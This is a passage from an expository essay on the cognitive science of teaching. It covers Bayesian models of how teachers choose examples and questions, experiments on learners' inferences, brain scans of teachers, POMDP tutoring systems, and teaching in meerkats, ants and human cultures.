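Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw random cards. Within each group, the researchers told half the people that a teacher had picked the cards and the other half that the cards were random. People who thought a teacher had picked their cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind they saw. The narrowest range came from people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them.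 Random cards tend to be of middling length, and these people apparently took them to mark the category's extremes. A teacher who uses the first examples to hand could mislead a class in the same way.

The last experiment used 86 undergraduates and sets of three variables with made-up names such as "ziffing", some of which could turn others on. People who were teaching chose two variables to switch on, and their choices matched the model's predictions closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Learners saw some ambiguous evidence. For example, if someone switches on the first variable twice and all three come on both times, the first may cause the other two directly, or it may cause the second, which causes the third. A teacher with a chain in mind would have switched on the second variable to show the other link, so a learner who believes a teacher made the choices should favour the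 direct explanation. Learners did favour it, although for those who hadn't taught first, the difference from the control group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

People who had taught before they learned showed all seven effects that the model predicted for learners in the first and third experiments. Those who only learned from a teacher showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that teaching leaves people with remembered examples, so they don't have to work out afresh what a teacher would do. The difference also suggests that learners don't automatically reason about their teachers as thoroughly as the model's learners do.

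Shafto and colleagues say that the model describes the outcome of the reasoning, which the mind may reach some other way. Simple rules such as "mark the corners" or "show the shortest, the longest and a typical one" would produce much the same choices without any thought about a learner's beliefs. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* compares such rules with reasoning about the learner's beliefs, in experiments on teaching with graphs.

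An older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, which Shafto and colleagues reanalyse, is some evidence against the simplest rules, such as always marking a category's edges. People taught categories of semicircles, such as small ones with a line at an acute angle, in which examples near the boundary were hard to tell apart. They mostly chose examples well away from the boundary, so people at least adjust their examples to what a learner can make out. The model makes the same choice once it allows for learners misperceiving the examples.

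### What learners read into an example

The same action can teach a learner more or less depending on why she thinks someone did it. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, describes a box with two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. Either button might be enough by itself, or it might take both.

If the learner knows nothing about Bob's reasons, the three possibilities are equally likely. Now suppose she knows that he understands the box and wants the light on. If one button were enough, he could have pressed it alone, and if he had no preference, he would press both only half the time. If the box needs both, he had no choice. The probability that it needs both rises to

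$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 50\%$$

If Bob pressed both buttons to teach her how the box works, she can be almost certain that both are needed. If one were enough, he would have pressed only that one to avoid confusing her.

Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Suppose Tim pulls one knob on a complicated toy and it squeaks. If he is teaching someone about the toy and stops there, the learner should conclude that squeaking is probably all it does. The learner couldn't conclude this if Tim had pulled the knob just because he loves squeaking. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths mention related work in which preschoolers explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated it, but not after someone who didn't know about the toy did the same thing. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher only demonstrates carrying in the units column might think that carrying doesn't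 happen anywhere else.

The psychologist Hyowon Gweon builds a general account of social learning on inferences like these. Gweon (2020) argues that people learn from evidence that others produce, judge others by how informative they are, and produce evidence to help others learn. *Inferential social learning* (2021) contrasts this with the idea that social learning is passive copying and trusting of others. Teachers and learners both use an intuitive understanding of how people think, plan and act, which Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) call commonsense psychology in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*.

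The paired equations fit this account well, and could cover judging informants too. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths suggest that a learner could infer a teacher's α from the examples he gives. Suppose she finds out that all three squares on the strip were in, and remembers that the teacher labelled two neighbouring ones. A teacher who picks at random does that two times in three, but one with an α of 5, planning for a learner who takes examples at face value, does it only about 6% of the time. If she began with even odds, the probability that he is the careful one is now

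$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.67} \approx 8\%$$

She would be wise to read less into his next example.

Gweon gives a central role to the expected utility of learning, which is also the basis of the expected-gain rule. Picking the best examples of something is no use if it wasn't worth teaching. An article from Stanford's Bing School, a nursery school, describes a study of how children choose what to teach. The researchers' model predicted the choices from the rewards the learner would get minus the effort of learning. As it predicted, children more often chose to teach the difficult toy with the more exciting result. A learner can work out an easy toy with little effort, so teaching it saves her almost nothing. Similarly, a teacher with ten minutes left might do better to explain borrowing than to point out a slip that the pupil will notice when she checks her work.

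### Teachers in a brain scanner

If teachers choose examples by working out what the learner will believe, their brains should track that belief. To test this, Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples to teach learners the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. Of the models they compared, the one that best described these choices was one in which the teacher picks the evidence that most increases the learner's belief in the correct answer.

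The teachers also predicted how well learners would do, and their predictions closely matched the results of 140 other people whom the researchers tested on the teachers' examples. They did much better than the tutors who thought their pupils understood the circulation of the blood. The format may explain much of the difference, because the teacher can see the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and doesn't have to think of them himself.

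In several brain regions, activity rose and fell with how strongly the learner should believe the correct answer, given the examples. These were the temporoparietal junction on both sides, towards the back of the head above the ears, and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Both play specialized roles in processing social information.

This fits the idea that teachers represent what learners believe, but a correlation with brain activity can't establish it. A learner will be surer of the right answer when the question is easy and the examples are clear, and the teacher will probably feel more confident then too. Researchers have to separate all of these factors to tell which one a brain region tracks. Even if a region does track the learner's belief, the teacher might not use it to choose examples, and the activity could reflect an afterthought about how the lesson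 will go. To show that teachers need the region, researchers would have to disrupt its activity and see whether people then choose worse examples. The scans also don't show that the brain goes back and forth between teacher and learner as the equations do.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of teaching. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, volunteers in a scanner watched someone make tools. The researchers expected mentalizing regions to become active only when the toolmaker adjusted his movements to teach, for example by pointing out a crucial part. They found little sign of this, and the volunteers seemed to rely mostly on the network for technical reasoning. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these volunteers were watching a lesson rather than giving one, but much teaching of practical skills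 may depend more on understanding the tool than on understanding the pupil.

### Showing, doing and telling

When a teacher demonstrates something, his actions have to do two jobs at once. They have to get the task done, and they have to let someone see how it works. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, model this by adding a second reward to ordinary planning:

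$$R_{\text{show}} = R_{\text{task}} + \kappa\,\big[b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}\big]$$

Here $b$ is the observer's belief in the true description of the task, before and after the demonstrator's latest move, and κ is how much the demonstrator values raising that belief. Suppose a detour lowers his reward for the task by 0.5 but raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9. He should take it if 0.4κ is more than 0.5, which means κ is above 1.25. Someone who is only doing the task has a κ of zero and never takes the detour.

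The demonstrations came from an earlier study by the same group. People moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points, stepping on tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points a step, and the players knew which. Half simply played. The researchers told the other half that someone else would watch and needed to learn which colours were safe. People who were showing sometimes went back and forth over the same tiles to inform the watcher, which would waste time if they were just trying to reach the goal. The showing model explained behaviour significantly better than a plain planning model for seven of the eight colour combinations among people who were showing, but for only one among people who were just playing.

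Ho and colleagues then showed all 464 demonstrations to new volunteers and asked them which colours were safe. They told some volunteers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. Demonstrations by people who had meant to teach multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, which would raise a volunteer who was otherwise right 75% of the time to about 82%. Being told that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise the same volunteer to about 77%.

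Believing that someone was teaching them raised people's confidence about as much as a better demonstration did, by a little over 3 points on a scale of 100, but it improved their learning much less. Some of what pupils gain from thinking "he's showing me this for a reason" may therefore be unwarranted confidence.

A teacher adding two numbers on the board faces the same choice as the players. If he does 28 + 35 as he would for himself, he quickly writes a 3 and a small 1, and the boy with the carrying rule may not see which digit went where. To show it, he can stop at 8 + 5 = 13, cover the 1, write the 3 under the line and only then put the 1 above the next column. The choice of sum also matters. With 21 + 34, no column reaches ten, so the boy's rule and the correct one give the same answer, and even a perfect demonstration would not correct his mistake.

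The teacher could also explain the rule. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths compared explanation with demonstration in a cooperative teaching game in which the teacher and the learner didn't always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

In arithmetic, for example, "Write the units and carry the ten" is precise and covers every sum that needs carrying. But it means little to a child who doesn't see that the 1 in 13 stands for ten. A demonstration with counters depends less on how he reads the digits, though he has to work out for himself when the same steps apply.

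The expected-gain rule can weigh these against each other. Say that an explanation is worth 10 to a child who sees the digits as the teacher does and 2 to one who doesn't, while a demonstration is worth 7 to either. (These numbers are invented too.) If $p$ is the probability that the child sees them as the teacher does, explaining is better when

$$10p + 2(1-p) > 7$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 0.63. People who know a subject well tend to overestimate $p$, so they will probably explain in many cases where they should have demonstrated.

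## Checking the guess through questions and feedback

A teacher who isn't sure whether a child sees the 1 in 13 as a ten can put out thirteen counters and ask him to show her which counters the 1 stands for. If he pushes forward a single counter, she should probably demonstrate carrying before she tries to explain it. But questions take time that could go to teaching, and some wouldn't help her decide anything.

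### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the possible answers would lead to different lessons, and if choosing the better lesson gains more than the question costs. The value of a question $q$, before subtracting its cost, is

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_\ell G(\ell \mid a) \;-\; \max_\ell G(\ell)$$

Here $a$ is an answer and $G(\ell \mid a)$ is the expected gain from lesson $\ell$ once the teacher has heard that answer. The first term is the expected gain if she asks and then picks the best lesson, and the second is the expected gain if she picks a lesson now.

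Take the child who wrote 50 − 23 = 33. With the invented lesson values from before, the teacher's best choice is to explain borrowing from the beginning, for an expected gain of 8. If she first sets 81 − 38, this is what could happen:

| Answer | Chance | Best lesson | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 69% | Aimed at smaller-from-larger | 9.9 |
| 43 | 23% | Aimed at copying under a zero | 9.4 |
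| Anything else | 8% | Borrowing from the beginning | 8.0 |

The average gain is about 9.6, so asking the question adds about 1.6. If he answers 43, a second question of the same kind adds only about 0.4, because the teacher is already fairly sure what to teach.

Setting 70 − 46 instead would have no value, since both faulty procedures give 36. Even 81 − 38 would have no value if the general lesson gained 10 whichever procedure the child used, because the teacher would learn which one it was but still give the same lesson.

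Like Bayes' rule, the formula compares only the hypotheses the teacher starts with. It treats "anything else" as noise because both hypotheses make such answers equally likely. But if the child writes 119, he has probably added, and the teacher should reconsider what he was doing in the first problem. Asking "Show me how you did it" can therefore be more useful than the formula implies, because it can reveal a procedure she hadn't thought of.

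### Planning while unsure

*Know Thy Student* (2022) describes a computer teacher that asks all its questions before it starts teaching. It uses the student's responses to estimate what kind of student it has, then builds a lesson for the most likely kind. Most human teachers alternate between questioning and teaching, and each lesson changes the knowledge they are trying to measure.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, can represent a teacher who is unsure what a learner knows. The food truck study used one to model a student who didn't know what was behind a building. In teaching, the hidden state is what the learner knows, and the actions are lessons and questions. The transition model gives the probability that a lesson changes the learner's knowledge. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a POMDP also includes observations, such as the learner's answers, and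 the probability of each observation in each state.

The teacher's belief $b$ gives a probability to every knowledge state $s$. After she takes action $a$ and gets response $z$, her new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto P(z \mid s',a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum allows for what the lesson probably did to the learner. The term in front of it is the likelihood of his response.

Suppose a teacher is certain that a child copies the bottom digit under a zero, and she gives a lesson that works 70% of the time. She should now be 70% sure that he can borrow. She then asks him to solve 60 − 25. The correct answer is 35, but the copying rule gives 45. With the same likelihoods as before (0.9 and 0.02), an answer of 35 raises her confidence to 99%, and 45 lowers it to 5%. The question teaches him nothing, but she can use his answer to decide whether to move on. A POMDP counts this benefit because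 the value of an action includes the better choices it makes possible later.

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011), in *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, used this framework to plan what a computer should teach next. In one of their tasks, the letters A to F stand for the numbers 0 to 5 in some order, and the learner has to work out which is which from sums. The sum A + B = 1 narrows the 720 possible orders to 48, and A + C = 2 then narrows them to 6.

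The computer can show an example, ask a question without giving the answer, or ask one and then give the answer. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, list the time each takes, estimated from people who did the task: 7.0 seconds for an example, 6.6 for a question and 12.0 for a question with the answer. Learners also failed to take in some examples, at an estimated rate of 14% to 34%, depending on how the researchers modelled the learner.

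These figures suggest that questions are most useful when they might save a long lesson. Suppose a learner misses an example 15% of the time. Asking about it and repeating it only if necessary takes 6.6 + 0.15 × 7.0, or about 7.7 seconds on average. Showing it again takes 7.0 seconds, so the teacher might as well do that. Now suppose one question could check four examples at once. There is about a 48% chance that the learner missed at least one, so asking first and repeating all four if necessary takes about 20 seconds on average, compared with 28 for repeating them regardless.

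The later journal version, *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), reports that this kind of planning can speed up learning in two tasks, compared with baseline methods. Brückner and Nioche repeated the work with simulated learners only. They got similar results for the letters, with one exception. In the second task, the learner must find a rule for numbers up to 100, such as "multiples of 5". Planning beat choosing examples at random, but it had no clear advantage over a simpler method that always shows the example expected to be most informative.

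That simpler method includes no questions, so it can't detect when a learner has gone wrong. Its success suggests that a steady supply of good examples can sometimes make up for a lack of diagnosis, at least with simulated learners who have no stubborn misconceptions. One of the planners could use questions, but it modelled the learner as someone who keeps track of every possible rule. It tended to overestimate the learners and didn't detect the error, which suggests that questions are not much use to a teacher who is wrong about how her pupils learn.

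### Asking or telling

In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2020) tested whether people balance questions and instructions as a POMDP model predicts. Volunteers guided a computer "student" to build a tower from a red, a blue and a green block. They couldn't see the student's blocks but knew the blocks started in one of two equally likely arrangements. They lost one point for each question, such as "Is the red block on the table?", and one for each instruction to move a block, or two if the instruction was impossible. They gained ten points if the final tower was right and lost ten if it was wrong.

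A teacher can sometimes do better by not asking. Suppose the goal is red on blue on green, and either the blocks are all on the table or blue is already on green. The teacher can say "move the blue block onto the green block" and then "move the red block onto the blue block", which works in both cases. If she loses the usual point for a redundant instruction, she loses two points in total. If she asks first, she loses one point for the question and one or two for the moves, an average of 2.5.

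In the first experiment, 50 people played ten rounds with a student that always answered truthfully and did as it was told. The researchers chose the rounds so that the model's best opening was a question in five of them and an instruction in the other five. People opened with a question 82.6% of the time, and in every round they earned less on average than the model.

They did adjust to the student, though. In the second experiment, 29 people taught a student that ignored one instruction in five. They kept asking questions throughout the round, even when they had seen its starting arrangement, which makes sense because each instruction left them less sure where the blocks were. Another 24 taught a student that gave a false answer one time in five. They asked more of their questions at the start, often with a second straight after the first. Some of them also asked when they already knew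 the arrangement and the student was certain to follow instructions, so they lost a point without learning anything new.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis suggest that people like to establish what a partner knows before they correct it, perhaps because they dislike uncertainty in general. I think there may also be a more practical reason. After one question, the teacher can plan for one arrangement instead of two, which could easily be worth a point to someone planning in her head. The habit would also suit ordinary teaching better than this game, because real teachers aren't told that there are exactly two possibilities and that one of them is right.

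The block game also supplied the questions, whereas a tutor teaching about the heart has to suspect a misconception before asking a question that would expose it. This may help explain why the tutors in the circulation studies missed so many misconceptions.

### What learners volunteer

Learners can also offer information without being asked. Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, studied this in two online experiments with 312 adults in total. In the first, teachers chose examples that took account of the learner's background knowledge and changed them in response to the learner's feedback. In the second, learners gave more feedback when the teacher's examples didn't fit what they already knew.

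"Hierarchical" means that the model represents uncertainty at more than one level. What a learner will conclude from an example depends on her background knowledge, so the teacher has to infer both. In the rectangle game, for example, the teacher might think at the upper level that there is an even chance the learner takes his two corner points for random ones. At the lower level, learners who think the points are random reach a different conclusion about the rectangle from learners who don't.

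Suppose a learner who thinks the points are random says "I still can't tell" 80% of the time, while one who understands them says it 10% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the learner says this, the chance that she thinks the points are random rises from 50% to 89%, and the teacher should add some points outside the rectangle. If she says nothing, the chance falls to 18%.

So silence is also informative, but only from a learner who would have spoken up if she were lost. If a shy learner complains only 20% of the time when she is lost, her silence lowers the probability that she is lost only from 50% to 47%. A teacher who takes her silence as a sign of understanding will be wrong about half the time. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) similarly found that simulated teachers who got no feedback from the robot they were teaching significantly overestimated how well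 it was doing.

This is even harder in a class of thirty, because the other pupils may not share one pupil's complaint. Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Inclusive Pedagogy*, argue that computational models of how teachers and students adapt to each other are still underdeveloped.

Learners sometimes know that their teacher has misjudged them but can't say so. Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, studied this situation with 60 children aged six to eight. Over a video call, each child played an easy and a hard round of a picture-matching game. The researchers had fixed the game so that every child finished the easy round and made no progress on the hard one. A "Teacher", who was really a recording, then appeared to see the results on a screen. The results shown were accurate for a third of the children. For another third, the screen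 wrongly showed that they had finished both rounds, and for the rest, that they had finished neither. The children couldn't correct the Teacher because they had been told that she couldn't hear them.

The Teacher then offered three new games: one she called "just right" for the child, worth 4 points a match; one she said might not be hard enough, worth 3; and one she called much too hard, worth 5. When she had seen the true result, 16 of 20 children chose the "just right" game first. When she had underestimated them, 11 of 20 chose the one she called much too hard. When she had overestimated them, 9 of 20 chose the one she said might not be hard enough, and 10 chose the "just right" game.

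To make sure the children weren't just ignoring an unreliable adult, the researchers had the Teacher get one of three judgements right with every child. She had named two unfamiliar objects earlier in the call, and she made more mistakes with the children whose scores she would later get right. The children seem to have reasoned about what she believed and corrected her advice in the right direction. They were less consistent when she had overestimated them, perhaps because choosing an easier game meant giving up points.

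This kind of correction helps the learner, but the teacher may misread it. A teacher who doesn't know she has underestimated a pupil might mistake his choice of the hardest exercise for overconfidence.

### How the check fails

"Do you understand?" is the easiest question to ask, but usually a poor one. The child in the earlier example has just had a lesson on borrowing that works 70% of the time. If he would say yes 95% of the time when he can now borrow and 80% of the time when he can't (because he wants to please the teacher or thinks he has followed), his "yes" raises the probability that he can borrow from 70% to 73%. A correct answer to 60 − 25 raised it to 99%.

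Asking again may not help either. It helped in the block game because the unreliable student's errors were independent, so one answer raised the teacher's confidence from 50% to 80% and a second, matching answer raised it to 94%. But a pupil who wrongly believes he understands will give the same answer however often the teacher asks. As with the walker's standing errand, the teacher needs a different kind of evidence, such as a new sum.

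Questions can also change the answers they are meant to check. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* considers what a child should make of an adult who knows the answer and asks "Is that your final guess?" If adults readily tell children that they are right but avoid telling them that they are wrong, the question is a hint. Suppose a child is 70% sure of her answer. She expects the adult to say "correct" 80% of the time when she is right and otherwise to ask a neutral question, and to ask one 90% of the time when she is wrong. After a neutral question, her confidence should fall to

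$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 34\%$$

A pupil told to "check that again" may well change her answer without having found any mistake in her working, because she takes the request as a hint that the answer is wrong. This makes the request a weaker test for slips, since a pupil with a misconception might also change his answer and might even hit on the right one. Teachers can reduce the problem by making the same request after right answers, so that it stops being a hint, and by asking how the pupil got the new answer.

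The hardest learners to check are those who can't tell what they are missing. Chen and colleagues' learners could notice when an example didn't fit what they knew, but the boy with the carrying rule would probably have found a lesson on carrying familiar and had no reason to complain about it. He wouldn't have asked for help with carrying either. *Probabilistic Pedagogy for Accelerated Learning* simulated students who request examples from a teacher. They learned most efficiently when the teacher could override their less informative requests, and this consistently worked better than giving them only what they asked for, however they chose their requests. A teacher can only do this if she has her own idea of what the student is missing.

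## Teaching without a model of the learner's mind

Some animals adjust their teaching to a pupil, apparently without any idea of what the pupil is missing. They seem to use a teaching heuristic, a simple rule for choosing what to teach that involves no model of the learner's mind. People use such rules too, and the rules often work well enough that an onlooker can't tell from one lesson whether the teacher thought about the learner.

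### Meerkats and ants

Meerkats are small carnivores that live in groups in southern Africa and eat scorpions and other prey that is hard to handle. Pups can't find their own food at first, so older meerkats, called helpers, bring it to them when they beg. The University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young* describes how helpers kill or disable prey for the youngest pups, often by removing a scorpion's sting, and hand over more live prey as the pups grow. If a pup hesitates, the helper nudges the prey towards it. If the prey escapes, the helper catches it about a quarter of the time and brings it back for another try, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*.

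Giving pups live prey fits the functional definition of teaching because the helper loses time and sometimes the prey, and the pups become better hunters through the practice.

Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe, who ran the study, tested how helpers judge what a pup is ready for. Pups' begging calls change with age, so the researchers played recordings of the calls to helpers. Helpers that heard young pups killed more of the prey they caught, and those that heard older pups left more of it alive, even though the real pups hadn't changed. When the recording didn't match the real pups' age, helpers brought live prey to pups too young to handle it and dead prey to pups that could have managed more.

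Other experiments confirm how much the calls matter. *Why do meerkat pups stop begging?* reports that recorded calls led adults to resume feeding pups that had stopped begging. In *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, adults repeatedly carried food to the loudspeaker playing the calls.

The playback experiment shows that pups' calls are enough to determine how helpers prepare prey, but it doesn't quite prove that helpers have no idea what pups can do. A misleading recording could also fool a helper that kept track of pups' abilities, especially since helpers often prepare prey out of the pups' sight. The best reason to doubt that helpers understand what pups can do is that their teaching doesn't carry over to new tasks. When researchers trained meerkats to get food from an apparatus, the trained animals were more likely to keep young onlookers away than old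 ones, although the young presumably had more to learn.

Mind-reading is an even less plausible explanation for how ants teach. In the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, an ant that knows the way to food leads a nestmate there, a behavior called tandem running. Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka describe a typical run in *Social Learning* (2006). The leader keeps walking as long as the follower keeps touching her with its antennae. Every so often the follower leaves to walk in a loop, possibly to memorize landmarks, and the leader stands still until it returns. If the gap between them grows too large while they are moving, the leader slows down and the follower speeds up.

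Science News' *Little Professor* reports that the trip takes four times as long as it would take the leader alone. But the follower finds the food much sooner than it would by itself, and can later lead other ants.

Tom Richardson, who studied the ants with Nigel Franks, told Scientific American that if an experimenter removes the follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second, the leader carries on. *Robot helps reveal how ants pass on knowledge* (2022) describes an experiment with a robot that mimics the leading ant and can take its place. The hair doesn't learn anything and the robot has no beliefs about what ants know, so the run evidently doesn't require either ant to represent what the other knows.

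*Teaching in tandem-running ants* (Franks and Richardson, 2006) describes tandem running as the first known case of teaching with feedback in both directions in a non-human animal. Because of this feedback, the leader doesn't have to estimate how much of the route the follower has learned. The follower decides when to go on. A tutor who says "tell me when you're ready" also leaves this judgement to the pupil, but this only works with pupils who can tell whether they are ready. The boy with the carrying rule would have said he was ready when he wasn't.

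Leadbeater and colleagues accept most of these findings but don't think they amount to teaching. In their view, the ant is only telling its nestmate where the food is. They would reserve "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, which the learner can use in many situations. By that definition, a parent who shows a child how to work out a homework problem is teaching, but one who just gives him the answer is not.

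This distinction is useful, but it concerns what the learner gets, not what the teacher thinks. Meerkats pass on scorpion handling, which is clearly a skill, by listening to begging calls.

### What teaching does and how it is done

Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, argue that explanations based on theory of mind confuse what teaching does, which is to promote learning in others, with how a teacher does it. Anyone who treats theory of mind as a prerequisite builds one possible mechanism into the definition of teaching and will overlook simpler ones, such as the rules that meerkats and ants use. Lomas and colleagues propose asking instead how flexible a form of teaching is and how sensitive it is to the pupil's needs, and then what abilities it requires.

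By those standards, meerkats are fairly sensitive but not flexible. They adjust to a pup's age and to what it does with its prey, but nobody has found them teaching anything other than how to handle prey. This seems to be typical of animals that teach. Mind-reading might therefore matter most for flexibility, since a teacher who can work out what someone doesn't know can use that ability to teach anything she understands herself.

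Strauss and Ziv start from a different definition, under which an act is teaching only if the teacher mentally represents a gap in knowledge and intends to close it. They can therefore accept all of biologists' findings about meerkats and still deny that meerkats teach. They regard teaching as a natural human ability that exists in every society, develops without formal instruction and doesn't occur in other animals.

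Their definition captures a real difference. A teacher who is trying to close a gap has a reason to try something else when the gap remains, whereas a helper that hears the wrong recording keeps bringing the wrong prey. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed the teacher's picture of the gap has to be. "She hasn't had this lesson yet" represents a gap, and a teacher could learn that from a timetable. The tutors who taught the circulation of the blood clearly meant to close gaps, but they missed nearly all of their pupils' wrong ideas.

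Brandl and colleagues argue that human teaching is a "cognitive gadget", a skill that children build from more general abilities by taking part in teaching and watching others do it. They reject the idea that it is a natural ability centred on mind-reading. Mind-reading is one of the general abilities involved. Others include spotting the difference between a beginner's performance and an expert's, tracking whether the beginner is improving, and resisting the urge to take over. How much each ability contributes depends on the culture. They suggest that without any experience of being taught, children would teach no better than other animals do, or not at all.

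Some of their evidence comes from a brain-imaging study by Apps and colleagues. Adults learned which of four keys went with each of four colours, then told a pupil whether each of his answers was right or wrong. As they watched, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed the pupil's prediction error, meaning the difference between the result and the goal. The same region signals errors when people learn from the results of their own actions. So a teacher giving simple feedback may rely on a very old learning mechanism, applied to the pupil's mistakes instead of her own.

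Their other evidence comes mostly from differences between societies. Fathers among the Chabu in Ethiopia show children how to butcher meat, correct them and give them carcasses to practise on. In an experiment where caregivers taught their children a game, Americans took the lead and explained, while people in Vanuatu shared the task with the child. Quechua caregivers in Peru traditionally teach through silent demonstration, but those with more years of school give more verbal instruction.

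Cultures also differ in who is expected to notice a learner's difficulties. Chinese teachers often expect students to recognize when they don't understand and ask for help, while American teachers have to watch for difficulties and anticipate them. The Chinese arrangement resembles the tandem run in that the learner signals to the teacher.

Hewlett and Roulette (2016) tested the anthropologist David Lancy's view that teaching is rare in small-scale societies and largely unnecessary for passing on culture. In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, they analysed an hour of video of each of ten Aka infants in central Africa, aged 12 to 14 months. They counted as teaching any change in a caregiver's behaviour that served to help the infant learn a skill or a piece of knowledge, and found several kinds. In one, the caregiver hands the infant a knife or a digging stick and perhaps watches, but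 gives no hint about how to use it. To do this, the caregiver needs to know that the infant is safe, but not what the infant believes about the tool.

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that cultural variation alone would also fit an inborn ability that adapts to its surroundings, so they combine it with evidence about general abilities and about how teaching practices have accumulated over generations. Even if they are right about where teaching comes from, it may still need mind-reading. Reading and writing are their example of a culturally evolved skill, and a skill that people learn from others can still depend on working out what someone else thinks. Brandl and colleagues also accept that adults often represent what their pupils know. To find out what difference this makes, researchers need a task in which a teacher could choose well with or without representing the pupil's knowledge,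 and a way to tell which she did.

### A task that separates the two

*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, by Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues, reports three experiments with such a task. The Niv Lab (2026) at Princeton, where the work began, announced in July 2026 that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted the paper. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to language models, and they explain the method in detail in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*

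The teacher sees a map of circles joined by links. Each circle is worth some number of points. A learner starts at the top and moves down, straight or diagonally, collecting points until she reaches the bottom. She knows only some of the links and takes the best path she knows. The teacher sees every link and the path the learner took, then reveals one link to help the learner score as high as possible if she plans again. There are 40 rounds, each with a new learner, using 20 maps and their mirror images. The teacher never finds out how the learners did and doesn't know that they are computer programs.

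The Bayes-optimal teacher is a model that solves this by inverse planning. It works out which sets of known links would have made the learner's path her best choice. For each new link, it then averages the points that link would add to her score across those sets, which is the expected-gain rule applied to links instead of lessons.

In a small map with invented numbers, the start links to A, worth 1 point, and B, worth 4. A links to C, worth 1, and D, worth 3. B also links to D. The learner goes to A and then C, and scores 2.

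She can't know the link from A to D, because it would have given her 4 points. She also can't know both links on the route through B, which is worth 7. That leaves three cases, equally likely if every set of links was equally likely beforehand: she knows only the link from the start to B, only the one from B to D, or neither. Revealing A to D gains 2 points in all three. Revealing B to D gains 5 points, but only if she already knows how to reach B, so the expected gain is 5/3, or about 1.7.

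Harootonian and colleagues compared this teacher with several simpler ones. A weaker Bayesian model considers every set of links that makes the learner's path possible, whether or not the path was her best option. Another ignores the path entirely. The reward heuristic doesn't consider the learner at all, and just adds up the points at the two ends of each link. On the small map, the four models value the links like this:

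| Link revealed | Bayes-optimal | Path possible, not best | Path ignored | Reward heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4 |
| B to D | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Start to B | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4 |

Only the Bayes-optimal teacher prefers the link from A to D. The weaker Bayesian models still allow that the learner may know that link, because they don't account for why she didn't use it. Other rival models include one that favours links near the bottom and two that treat the map as a puzzle and value each link without reference to any learner.

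To find out which model describes a particular teacher, the researchers used the softmax choice rule to turn each model's values into probabilities, then found the β that made the teacher's choices most likely. Suppose the best fit is a β of 3 for the Bayes-optimal model and 1 for the reward heuristic. Revealing A to D is then about 13 times as likely under the Bayes-optimal model as under the heuristic, while revealing B to D is about four times as likely under the heuristic. Evidence like this accumulates over 40 rounds. The comparison also penalizes models with more adjustable parameters, since extra parameters make any set of choices easier to fit.

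We learn almost nothing about the teacher from a map on which both models rate the same link highest, just as 70 − 46 couldn't distinguish between the two faulty subtraction procedures.

### Who considers the learner, and when

The distribution of people's average scores had two peaks. The higher-scoring group mostly chose as if they were inferring what the learner knew, and the lower-scoring group chose as if they were following a heuristic. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract on the task, describes teachers as blending the two strategies, with the most effective teachers including some inference about the learner. So the groups probably differ in how much they rely on each strategy, and some people may use both.

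The heuristic is reasonable because it takes almost no thought and can still score well. The researchers score each choice as a share of the best expected gain available. On the small map, a teacher who follows the points and reveals B to D gets 1.7 out of 2, or 83%.

They also adapt their strategy to their surroundings. In the third experiment, people taught on 15 practice maps and then on five test maps where the reward heuristic did badly. Some people practised on maps where the heuristic picked the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher, and others on maps where it picked a much worse one. People who had practised where the heuristic worked relied on it more and did worse on the test.

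The effect of practice is a little surprising, since the teachers never saw whether their teaching had helped. They may have improved because they could sometimes see that the heuristic had picked a bad link. If the link with the most points is one the learner has just used, a teacher can see that revealing it is pointless, and may start to think about what the learner knows. When the heuristic always gives a sensible answer, nothing prompts her to do this.

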